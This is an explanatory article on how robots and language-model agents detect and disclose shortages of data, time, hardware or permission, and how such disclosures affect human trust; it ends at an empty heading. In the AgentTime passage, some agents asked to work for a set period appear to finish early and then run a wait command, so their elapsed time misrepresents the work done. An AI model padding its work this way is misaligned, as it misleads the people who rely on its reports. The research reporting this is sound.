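# How machines should tell people that they lack the data, time, hardware or permission for a task, and what this does to trust

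## What counts as a resource limit, and what is meant by trust?

A resource limit is a shortage of data, time, hardware or permission that keeps a system from doing a particular task as well as its user expects. Even a machine that can do the task in general may be limited because a sensor has failed, a file is missing, the deadline is too close, or nobody has granted access to the records. A disclosure is a message from the system, or the company that provides it, that tells the user about the limit. Research on disclosures comes from shipping, aviation, robotics, automated driving and, more recently, language models. Much of it is about whether disclosures change how much people trust the machine and what they leave to it.

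The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in June 1995 after its GPS receiver lost satellite data. *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to shipowners, describes the equipment. The NTSB later established that the receiver's antenna cable came apart about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It signalled the change by chirping for less than a second, showing "SOL" and "DR" on its screen, changing one bit in its data stream from valid to invalid, and closing a switch meant for an external alarm. But nobody had wired an alarm to the switch, the receiver was behind a wall some 15 feet from the officers' console, and the autopilot's software never checked the bit. The autopilot did compare the GPS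 position with its own estimate, and a gap of more than 200 metres would have set off a loud alarm. But both positions now came from the same speed and heading inputs, so they agreed. Some 31 hours later the ship hit a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

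The cognitive scientist Donald Norman had described this pattern six years earlier in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), where he blamed the trouble on poor feedback rather than the amount of automation. Automatic equipment had become powerful enough to take over people's work, he wrote, but it could not handle every abnormality, and it gave its human controllers too little information when a situation went beyond it. The subject grew out of this kind of work on operators, the people who work with a system and decide when to leave a task to it, such as pilots, ships' officers and controllers of industrial plants. From the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might govern people's dealings with automation as it governs their dealings with each other, and laboratory studies in the following decades tested the idea. John Lee and Katrina See reviewed that work in *Trust in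 automation* (2004), and later researchers still take their definitions from the review. The aim of matching an operator's trust to what the machine can do comes from the same literature, as Benk and Sokol point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

### Four kinds of shortage

The examples below are invented. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools such as databases, files and web services.

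| Shortage | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A delivery robot has no map of a newly built wing | An agent must total the year's sales, and the table stops in August |
| Time | A robot needs ten minutes to fetch a part that the assembler needs in four | An agent must check 3,000 contracts before a meeting in an hour |
| Hardware | Dust covers the camera that guides a robot's gripper | The files are too large for the memory of the machine that must process them |
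| Permission | A hospital robot may not enter a patient's room | An agent has no right to open a colleague's calendar |

One shortage often causes another. On the Royal Majesty, for example, a hardware fault, a broken cable, left the receiver without data. Computing power and time can partly replace each other, since a slower machine may finish the same job if the user can wait.

Robotics researchers have included some of these resources in their definition of competence. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (2022), by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, defines proficiency for a robot with a given set of sensors, moving parts and computing resources. Proficiency depends on how likely the robot is to accomplish a task, and how fully, within a time limit, under a given range of conditions and by the standards that apply in that setting.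 The definition covers hardware and time but leaves out permission, which matters more for an agent with access to someone's mailbox than for a robot sorting screws.

### What a resource limit is not

A resource limit differs from a lack of skill. The practical test is whether the same system succeeds once it has what was missing. A robot that drops parts because of a dusty lens needs its lens cleaned, while a robot that never learned to grip round objects needs retraining or replacement. If a robot rates itself good at a task and then does badly, Norton and colleagues want it to consider whether it lacks proficiency or has met circumstances outside its control. Their definition blurs the line a little, because it counts the sensors as part of the robot, so a dusty lens makes the robot less proficient. The distinction is still worth keeping because the operator has to decide what to do next.

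Refusing a task on policy grounds is different from lacking permission for it. A provider may forbid a task to all its users, and nothing a user supplies at the time will change the answer. When permission is missing, someone such as the patient, the colleague or the account owner could grant it, and the work would go ahead. Privacy rules create hard cases because a single rule may allow one person to give consent and bar another from asking for it.

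In practice, the most trouble comes from confusing a resource limit with general uncertainty about an answer. Norton and colleagues separate uncertainty from the prediction of performance, since a robot can be highly confident that it will fail. A resource limit is often a plain fact of that sort, such as that the table stops in August. Uncertainty also has many sources besides missing resources. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a National Academies committee for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, adopts a scheme that separates four of them: the data (missing, late, noisy or contradictory data, or unreliable sensors), the way the system's algorithms combine and classify the data, its projection of future events, and whether the chosen action will have the desired result. Missing data and failing sensors belong to the first of these, but an operator can't distinguish them from other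 causes of doubt using a single confidence figure.

Norton and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to carry a bin of screws to a person who is building gearboxes. The robot estimates that it will probably fail and warns, "I am unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it." The person does not understand why and has to ask. The bin may be too heavy, the camera may be dirty, or the robot may never have learned to lift bins, and each problem calls for a different response.

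### Where the information sits

The part of a system that detects a shortage may be unable to alert the user. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver detected the loss of data, but the autopilot steered by the receiver's output without checking its validity, and the officers watched the autopilot. After the accident, the owner installed a different GPS unit that cannot do dead reckoning and sends no position when it loses the satellites. The autopilot could therefore no longer treat an estimated position as a satellite fix, and the NTSB expected the same loss of data to set off the autopilot's own alarm at once.

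Knowledge of limits is similarly divided in a language-model agent. The model works from the text it receives, so it can report a missing file if it gets an error message, but it has little evidence of a failed search if the result looks the same as a search that found nothing. The software around the model can count tool calls, read the clock and check which accounts it can use, though its designers may not have it pass this information to the model. Some facts are available only to the provider, such as a cut in the computing power used for each answer during a busy period. A model that reports no limits may therefore be reporting accurately on everything it received. The National Academies committee asked for research on how people can recognise that an AI system is near the limit of its abilities, especially when the system cannot recognise this itself.

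### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the system or acting on its output.

Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a model borrowed from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Experience and information form beliefs about the machine, the beliefs give rise to an attitude, the attitude favours a certain intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect reliance. People sometimes have to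 rely on a system they distrust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

Over-reliance means relying on the system where it fails, and under-reliance means not relying on it where it would have succeeded. The older literature calls them misuse and disuse. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers as an example of disuse, and the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. The NTSB included the watch officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system in its finding of probable cause, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*.

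Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the system performs. Lee and See say trust has high temporal specificity when it follows the machine's capability from moment to moment, and low temporal specificity when it reflects only long-run performance. Temporal specificity is probably the property of trust that matters most for resource limits. The ship's officers may have judged GPS fairly on its long-run record, but they did not learn when that record stopped applying. A good disclosure would let trust fall for the current task and recover when the resource returns. It would also leave trust unchanged in unaffected equipment, such as the ship's LORAN-C unit, which takes its position from land-based radio stations and showed the correct position when the officers checked it after the grounding.

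### Measuring the attitude and the behaviour

Researchers measure trust by asking people, usually with questionnaires and rating scales, and reliance by watching what people do. When a person and a machine share a control task, the natural measure of reliance is how much of the work the person leaves to the machine. When the machine gives advice, experimenters often use the agreement fraction (how often the person's decision matches the advice) and the switch fraction (how often the person changes an initial decision after seeing the advice).

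Early results suggested that one measure might be enough for both trust and reliance. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature on this correlation and found it "quite low" on average across people, so someone who reports more trust than a colleague does not necessarily depend on the machine more. An average over many studies deserves more weight than one set of experiments, but this average concerns differences between people. One person's reliance may still change with their own trust. Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, so the operators who most need a warning may be the least likely to be looking at the display.

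Counting agreements has a flaw of its own, because it ignores whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that tried to do better, and 10 of them used a measure that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The person answers first, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Two ratios follow:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
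- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept to the right answer.

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, the adviser gets 80 right, and in 10 cases the person is right and the adviser is wrong. If the person adopts every piece of advice, the agreement fraction is 100 percent and accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent. Relative AI reliance is 20 out of 20, but relative self-reliance is 0 out of 10. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would call this a success and miss that the person caught none of the adviser's errors.

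Calculating these ratios requires a first answer from the person, which 20 of the 22 studies collected. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent gives no first answer, so the ratios do not apply directly. Participants were mostly laypeople or crowd workers, and seven studies simulated the AI system, so the findings may not hold for experts doing their own work.

Not everyone accepts calibrated trust as the goal. Benk and Sokol object that researchers treat it as distinct from appropriate reliance but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting agreements. They add that calibration presupposes a known right answer and a fixed set of options, which many real decisions lack. The National Academies committee similarly criticized studies that define trust as reliance or as compliance with a machine's advice. It cited conflicting evidence on whether calibration alone improves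 performance, and noted that relying on a machine that does a task worse than a person can still make sense if it frees the person for something more important. The committee also wanted researchers to measure distrust separately from trust, because of evidence that the two are related but not opposite ends of one scale. These objections don't make disclosure less useful, but a change in trust ratings alone does not show that anyone made better decisions.

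### Before, during and after the task

A disclosure depends on self-assessment, the system's own estimate of how well it will do, is doing or has done a task. Norton and colleagues divide self-assessment into these three stages. Before the task, the estimate is a prediction, and the operator can still supply what is missing or give the job to someone else. During the task, the system can compare its progress with what it expected and change its plan or ask for help, as when the robot in their example fails several times to pick up a screw. An assessment after the task can't prevent a failure, but it can stop the operator from acting on a poor result and inform the next estimate.

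The estimate can also take different forms. The simplest is a probability of success, a more developed one is a set of measurements that predict or bound performance, and the most demanding is an explanation of the causes. A probability may be enough for an operator deciding whether to step in, but an operator who needs to know which resource to supply needs an explanation. Norton and colleagues caution that not every form is possible in every problem.

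## How can a machine tell that it will fall short?

A machine can detect some resource limits directly. A gauge shows the battery level, a self-test finds a dead sensor, and a server returns "access denied". The machine has to infer other limits by estimating how well it will do, because no instrument detects that a map is out of date or that a plan needed another minute of computing. An agent also has to infer how long a task will take.

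In practice, checking what is available overlaps with predicting what the task will need. A robot with 30 percent of its battery left will fall short if the trip uses 40 percent, but that 40 percent is a prediction that depends on the load, the slope and how often the robot has to turn back. A refused request for a record needs less interpretation, though the machine still has to work out whether it can finish the task without the record.

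### Measurements and assumptions

A measured limit is usually easy to check, and it shows which resource is missing, so the operator knows what to supply. But it describes the machine rather than the task. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, monitor a robot's "vitals", physical signals that can indicate a drop in performance. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir point out in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) that such signals show degradation at one moment but do not predict whether it will affect the outcome. A hot motor may not affect the outcome if the robot has only ten metres left to drive.

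Designers can also have the machine check the assumptions behind its software. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, build on assumption-alignment tracking, which checks whether the designers' assumptions about hardware, surroundings and task still hold. For example, a planner may assume that the floor is dry and the doors on the route are open. If a check fails, the failed assumption points to a cause. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, doubt that designers can list every assumption, and they warn that checking them all could take more computing than the decisions themselves. A broken assumption may also change the odds of success without ruling it out.

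*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) groups self-assessment methods by algorithm. Test-based methods make statistical comparisons, learning-based methods train a model of the machine's competence, and knowledge-based methods reason from facts that experts have written down. In a knowledge-based system by Frasca and colleagues, the robot reasons from conditions that must hold before and after an action, and it can answer questions about expected durations and likely points of failure. Knowledge-based methods are probably the most natural way to handle permission, because a designer can write down a condition such as "the patient has agreed to a visit", but they can't account for conditions that nobody wrote down.

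### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Israelsen and colleagues prefer to look at the consequences of all the assumptions together. In their method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, the machine scores different parts of its own decision process. Their running example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Roadside sensors give uncertain information about the gang's position. A supervisor who does not know how the software works must approve or cancel each delivery before it starts.

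The software treats the delivery as a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical description of the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward or penalty at each step. An algorithm known as a solver then computes a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. Five factors cover the process from the user's request to the result:

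- **Alignment with user intent:** whether the software has translated the user's wishes into the right goals and rewards.
- **Model and data validity:** whether its model of the world matches what it observes.
- **Solver quality:** whether its approximations, and the computing power behind them, are good enough for this task.
- **Expected outcome:** whether the policy leads to acceptable results, given how hard the task is.
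- **Historical performance:** what earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest, including attempts by other machines.

Most of the published work concerns solver quality and expected outcome. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) say in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that they studied these two and assumed the others were ideal, meaning that the machine perfectly understands the user and perfectly models the task. That is a large assumption for a machine that may lack data. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir have since added a calculation for model quality, but alignment and history are still mostly proposals.

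### From simulated runs to a phrase

The expected-outcome score requires a policy, a simulator and a threshold that marks the least acceptable result. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) used it for a simulated robot that crosses a grid containing obstacles, debris and craters. The robot loses 1 point for each move, gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for falling into a crater. Before a task, it runs its policy 100 times in simulation and records the total reward of each run. The experimenters set the threshold at zero, but in real use the operator would choose it.

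The calculation then needs two averages, both taken over all the runs. U is the average amount by which the reward exceeds the threshold, with runs below the threshold counted as zero. L is the average amount by which the reward falls short, with runs above the threshold counted as zero. In its simplest form, the formula of Israelsen and colleagues is

score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score ranges from −1, when every run falls short, to +1, when every run exceeds the threshold. A fuller version raises U and L to a power k, which controls how steeply the score changes around zero.

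Suppose that a successful run takes 40 moves and ends with 60 points, while a failed run ends in a crater after 20 moves with −120. If 80 of the 100 runs succeed, U is 0.8 × 60 = 48 and L is 0.2 × 120 = 24. The score is 24 / 72, or 0.33. Conlon and colleagues turn scores into phrases, with boundaries at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and the operator of this robot would read that it "has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Other success rates give these results:

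| Successful runs out of 100 | U | L | Score | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 57 | 6 | 0.81 | very good |
| 80 | 48 | 24 | 0.33 | good |
| 67 | 40.2 | 39.6 | 0.01 | fair |
| 50 | 30 | 60 | −0.33 | bad |
| 20 | 12 | 96 | −0.78 | very bad |

People can easily misread the phrases as probabilities. Conlon and colleagues told their participants that "fair" meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. In this example it means success in about two runs out of three, because a failure loses twice as much as a success gains. The weighting is deliberate, since an operator should care how badly things can go, but describing the phrases as chances hides it.

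One score can also represent very different risks, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. If 99 runs finish 2 points above the threshold and one run finishes 99 points below it, the score is again 0.33. An operator who could accept losing one of five robots, but not the only robot on site, would want to know which case applied. Israelsen and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for gains and losses, or separate scores for different outcomes.

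The threshold can also reflect a shortage of time. In one set of the truck's experiments, arrival earned 2,000 points and each step on the road took away 100. With a threshold of zero, a delivery was then acceptable only if the truck arrived within 20 steps without being caught. A tighter deadline raises the threshold, which lowers the score even though the truck and the roads are the same.

### Too little computing

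A low outcome score does not identify its cause. Israelsen and colleagues show this with a road network in which the truck normally has several escape routes. When they stopped the solver before it had finished improving the policy, every simulated reward was below zero and the score was −1. The score was correct, but a hopeless road network would get the same one, so a supervisor might cancel a delivery that only needed more computing time.

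The solver-quality score is meant to separate these cases. Before deployment, the designers run a "trusted" solver on many practice tasks, where it may use far more time and memory than the truck has. They then train a second model to predict how well the trusted solver would do on a new task. For the truck, the practice tasks were 341 randomly generated road networks, and the second model consisted of two neural networks. During use, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the rewards with the prediction. A score of 1 means that the truck's solver is about as good as the trusted one, 0 means much worse and 2 means much better.

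Israelsen and colleagues tested the score by changing how many steps ahead the solver searched. On a network with 13 intersections, the trusted solver searched 9 steps ahead. Solvers that searched 6 to 10 steps did about as well, and those that searched 1 to 3 did much worse. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted solver searched 25 steps ahead, and only those that searched 22 or 28 did about as well. The amount of computing that is enough for one job can therefore be far too little for a bigger job of the same kind.

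More computing did not always improve performance on the larger network, however. A solver that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the longer searches found enough danger to make the truck hesitate and incur penalties for delay. A machine therefore can't safely infer its performance from its computing budget alone. These results come from a simulated delivery problem, and in the tests of search depth the experimenters ran the trusted solver directly instead of predicting its results.

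### Reassessing during the task

A machine with little time or computing power may struggle to predict how well it will perform, because the computation needed for the outcome score grows with the number of simulated runs multiplied by the number of steps in each. An assessment made before the task can also go out of date when debris falls or a sensor degrades.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir deal with both problems by repeating the simulation only when something unexpected happens. The robot compares its earlier predictions with what it observes. For each variable the designer has chosen to monitor, such as position, it computes a surprise index by adding up the probabilities of all the events that were less likely, according to its model, than the one observed. The index is close to 0 when the observation is very surprising, and the robot uses the lowest value among its variables. If this value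 falls below a set limit, the robot runs new simulations and sends the operator an updated report. The new simulations may also show that the task is easier than predicted, in which case the operator can leave more to the robot. In their tests on simulated and real robots, the index responded to unexpected observations, and the method's accuracy and the amount of computation it needed depended on where they set the limit.

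The surprise index can reveal missing data or failing hardware when either makes measurements differ from the model's predictions. If a robot should have moved ten metres but its readings show four, a wheel may be slipping or the position sensor may be faulty. The operator cannot tell which from the index alone. The index also cannot help if a faulty sensor's readings match the model's predictions, which is roughly how the estimated positions on the Royal Majesty passed the autopilot's comparison.

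### Unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection compares a new input with the data used in training. One version takes the internal numbers that a neural network computes for a picture, measures how far they lie from those for the training pictures, and flags the picture if the distance exceeds a limit. Designers often set this limit using familiar examples that they kept out of training, for instance so that 95 percent of these pass.

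The method suits hardware faults and changes of setting that alter the input, such as dust on a lens or the first night shift of a robot trained by day. It misses shortages that leave the input looking normal, such as a sales table with no data after August. A detector that examines pictures or text also has no information about the deadline or whether the user was entitled to the file.

False alarms are a serious problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90 percent of unfamiliar inputs and passes 95 percent of familiar ones will flag 9 of the 10, along with about 50 of the 990 familiar inputs. Only about 15 percent of its alarms will be correct. Even a correct alarm does not mean that the machine will fail, since a robot may drive well down a corridor that looks unlike anything in its training data.

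### Declining to answer

A classifier or decision aid often produces a confidence figure with each answer, and its designers can have it decline whenever the figure is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that it answers, and the error rate that matters is the rate among those answers. Raising the threshold normally lowers both. In the following invented example, a system receives 1,000 cases:

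| Rule | Cases answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 100% | 135 | 13.5% |
| Answer at 0.7 or above | 800 | 80% | 55 | 6.9% |
| Answer at 0.9 or above | 500 | 50% | 10 | 2.0% |

Under the strictest rule, the system declines 500 cases, 375 of which it would have answered correctly. A designer who cares only about wrong answers can always reduce them by making the system decline more often, but this also makes it less useful.

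The right confidence threshold depends on the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of declining. If a wrong answer costs 20 pounds and a person can handle a declined case for 2 pounds, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 2/20, or 10 percent, which means a confidence above 0.9. This works only if answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. If the confidence figure only ranks cases from easy to hard, the designer can still choose a useful threshold by testing the system on cases with known answers, but that threshold may fail when conditions change.

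A confidence threshold can catch missing data or a poor sensor if the shortage makes the case ambiguous. A blurred edge on an X-ray, for example, might lower the confidence of the system reading it. But a threshold would miss the gap in the table that stops in August, because the sum of the available rows is clear. A low confidence figure also doesn't identify the cause. An access check handles missing permission better, since a system may be very confident about an answer that it has no right to look up.

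### Handing the case to a person

Learned deferral takes account of who will do the work if the machine doesn't, which a confidence threshold does not. Designers collect cases for which they have the machine's answer, a person's answer and the correct one, and train a rule to send each new case to whichever is likely to do better, after allowing for the person's time. If the machine is right 70 percent of the time on some type of case and the person only 60 percent, the machine should keep it despite its low confidence. If the machine is right 92 percent of the time and the person 99, handing over may be worthwhile.

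Robots can learn similar rules while they work. Israelsen and colleagues describe systems by Basich and colleagues and by Svegliato and colleagues that learn from experience and human feedback how much autonomy suits different operating conditions and when to involve a person. Israelsen and colleagues object that such systems are designed to improve performance on a specific task, while a supervisor choosing among tasks needs an assessment that covers a range of them.

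Learned deferral works best for shortages that recur. If afternoon glare regularly blinds a camera, the pattern will appear in the training record, and the rule can hand over those cases even if nobody has identified the glare as the cause. The rule can also hand over jobs that are likely to run out of time, if the record includes jobs that the machine failed to finish before a deadline. A new fault or a newly withdrawn permission will not be in the record. The rule may also send a case to someone who is no better able to handle it. For example, nobody can total the year's sales without the figures for September to December, so it is more useful to ask for the file.

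### Testing a self-assessment

All these methods depend on what their designers gave them to work with, and simulation can hide this dependence. A robot whose model leaves out the dust on its lens will simulate a hundred runs with a clean lens and may report very good confidence. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have this limitation. They also largely assume that perception works, and their scores require full predictions of the outcome, which are much harder to get from systems that learn to act without a model of the world. The framework provides a partial check, because doubts about the model should make an operator trust a good outcome score less. But the machine can run that check only if it has some evidence against the model.

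Comparing a machine's self-assessments with its results shows how accurate they are. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. If a robot predicts an 80 percent chance of success on each of ten tasks, its score is 0.16 if eight succeed and 0.34 if only five do. A robot that always fails and always predicts failure gets a perfect 0, so evaluators also need to measure how well the robot does the job.

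DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on competency-aware machine learning. Israelsen and colleagues report that, beyond achieving accurate predictions, participants had to measure whether the machine's assessments captured every influence on its competence and the effect of each, and whether the machine maintained the level it had stated. To test these properties for resource limits, a tester has to take resources away on purpose. The tester can smear the lens, remove four months from the table, halve the computing time or revoke access to a folder, and then check whether the machine's estimate of its performance falls by as much as its performance does. A good Brier score from tests in which nothing was missing is little evidence that it will.

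## Can AI agents judge how much time and budget a task will take?

Unlike the robots in the earlier examples, a language-model agent can rarely try a task a hundred times in a simulator before starting. It estimates time and cost from what it learned in training and from the text it receives while it works. That text consists of tokens, units about the length of a short word, and doesn't record how long each token took to produce.

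Garikaparthi (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model has learned how long many tasks take people and can get the current time from the surrounding software, but cannot observe its own speed or the time that passes while it writes. Its speed also depends on hardware that the text it processes does not describe. In Garikaparthi's illustration, the same 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 through a provider's online service and 20 on a consumer graphics card. Some providers also offer the same model at several speeds, so an accurate estimate may become wrong if the speed changes.

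Models have the same problem with costs. The software around a model can count tokens, add up charges and measure how much of the context window (the limited amount of text a model can work with at once) is full. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attaches a token count to every response it sends to a customer's program. The model receives this count only if a program passes it on.

### Forecasts before the task

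Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds each of 68 short tasks would take them, and then timed the tasks. The tasks included coding, summarising and answering questions, and took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median ratio of estimated to actual time was 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o. The overestimate of 4 to 7 times reported in the paper's abstract describes only these two OpenAI models. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, had median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78, so they underestimated more often than not, and their estimates had no significant relation to the actual times.

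The four models were nearly always right about which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer, though the times often differed by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi then picked 26 harder pairs, on which the models scored between 46 and 58 percent, about what they would get by guessing. In 11 of these pairs, the task labelled as harder was quicker, and GPT-5 got only 2 of the 11 right. It may have been judging time by apparent difficulty, but the evidence is weak, because if all four models had guessed at random, at least one would have scored that low about one time in eight.

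*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on much longer work. Its 222 tasks came from 18 existing benchmarks and ranged from exam questions to programming and automated research. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each ran in their developer's own software at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much computation a model does before it answers. The agents forecast how long each task would take, then did it in a separate session with no time limit. In the table, a typical miss of 2 means the time was double or half what it should have been. The last two rows come from separate runs in which the agents were told to work for a set period.

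| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical miss of the forecast | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Runs ending within 5% of the requested period | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical miss of the requested period | 2.9 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

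Forecasts rose roughly in proportion to running times, so the agents did distinguish long jobs from short ones, but their forecasts for individual jobs were imprecise. Fable's were typically off by a factor of 2.6, so a job it forecast at 15 minutes could easily take 6 minutes or 39. Sol's error came mostly from consistently forecasting about three times too long, and a developer could remove much of it by dividing the forecasts by three. A fixed correction would not work for Fable and Astra, whose errors scattered more widely in both directions.

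Garikaparthi thought the models' time estimates for their own work reflected how long a human would take. That explanation is probably too simple for newer models. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime*, Fable 5's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long.

### Working to a set time, and looking back

For the set-period runs, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added one instruction to each task, telling the agent to work for a full period of between one minute and 60 hours, and timed the agent from outside. Fable mostly took as long as the job seemed to need. When the requested period was 16 times longer, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer, while Astra worked 12.1 times longer. All the agents could look up the time, but this helped only once they did so. In one trial, with Fable running in OpenAI's software,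 the instruction allowed 75 seconds for a chemistry question. Fable thought for ten minutes before it checked the clock, and it answered after 15 minutes.

An agent can also run for the requested time without working throughout. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that made it wait. In another 74, it re-checked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. A report that the agent "worked for an hour" can therefore give the correct elapsed time and still mislead the person who asked for an hour's work.

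Agents were much better at estimating how long a finished job had taken, provided they still had the session record. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were then typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, that factor rose to 5.4, and it reached about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. The researchers also removed the models' hidden reasoning, so the missing timestamps may not explain the whole change. But the agents' logs were full of usable clues, such as a line showing that a test had finished in 2.34 seconds. The models in Garikaparthi's study had no such clues when estimating how long a single answer had taken, and GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took about 8.

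### Will the budget last?

An operator who has set a spending limit needs to know during the job whether the agent can still finish within it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B could judge this. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, search questions, repairs to real software, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, weeks and storage space.

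The researchers recorded each agent's run and then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time, with a summary of what the run had used so far. At each turn, the model had to estimate a range for what it still needed or report that it could not finish within the budget. They replayed finished runs because estimating during a run would have used tokens and changed the usage they were measuring.

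In all 20 combinations of model and type of work, the estimates were too low more often than too high. On runs that succeeded, the best result was Gemini's on the warehouse, where its ranges contained the real figure about half the time. Qwen's ranges for the search questions never did. On runs that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when an operator has few options left.

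These models underestimated the tokens they needed, while the agents in *AgentTime* overestimated their time. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues found the same underestimation of tokens at the start of a task, so the stage of the work does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that training text contains many human durations but few token counts. Because the errors run in opposite directions, an operator can't apply one standard correction to all of an agent's resource estimates.

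The warnings were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model labeled it impossible would have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving was largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which also had the highest false alarm rate, at 6.6 percent of the checks on runs that succeeded. The rate for Opus 4.7 was 2.2 percent.

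The absence of a warning is weak evidence that the budget will last. Even with a check at every turn, the rule would have stopped only 124 of GPT-5.2 Instant's 215 failed runs and 62 of Opus 4.7's 169. In addition, the study measured answers to a direct question, and an agent that can answer correctly when asked may not volunteer a warning.

In the warehouse test, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple projection that assumed spending would continue at its average rate. If an agent has spent 50,000 dollars in 5 of 12 turns, the projection gives 70,000 dollars for the other 7. The projection was often about as accurate as the models for money, but the models did better on storage space, especially early in a run. The projection can only be used when the number of turns is known, as in a warehouse plan, and that number is usually not known for a software repair.

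Training improved models' judgement of whether they could finish a task within budget more than their estimates of how much they would need. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, at first judged correctly 25.5 percent of the time whether it could finish a puzzle within the budget, and training on examples raised this to about 90 percent. Even after further training, the ranges it gave for the budget needed contained the real figure only 47 percent of the time. Trained models kept between 17 and 36 percent of their score when the researchers moved them to a different type of task.

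### Data that go out of date

Time also affects whether an agent has the data it needs. If it looked up free seats on a flight an hour ago, that information may now be out of date, and no error message will appear. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations in which a user asks about something the agent has already looked up. They varied the time since the lookup and had people judge whether the agent should look again or answer from the earlier result. They then scored 18 models on the cases where people clearly agreed, using a measure on which guessing gives 50 percent.

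The best model scored just above 55 percent without timestamps, and none scored above 65 percent with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps made most models look things up more often, even when people thought it unnecessary. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed instructions with example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, and extra training produced large gains in small open models. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better, but the result suggests that timestamps alone are not enough. A program can instead calculate the age of the data from the times of the lookup and the answer, and display it.

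### Showing the agent what is left

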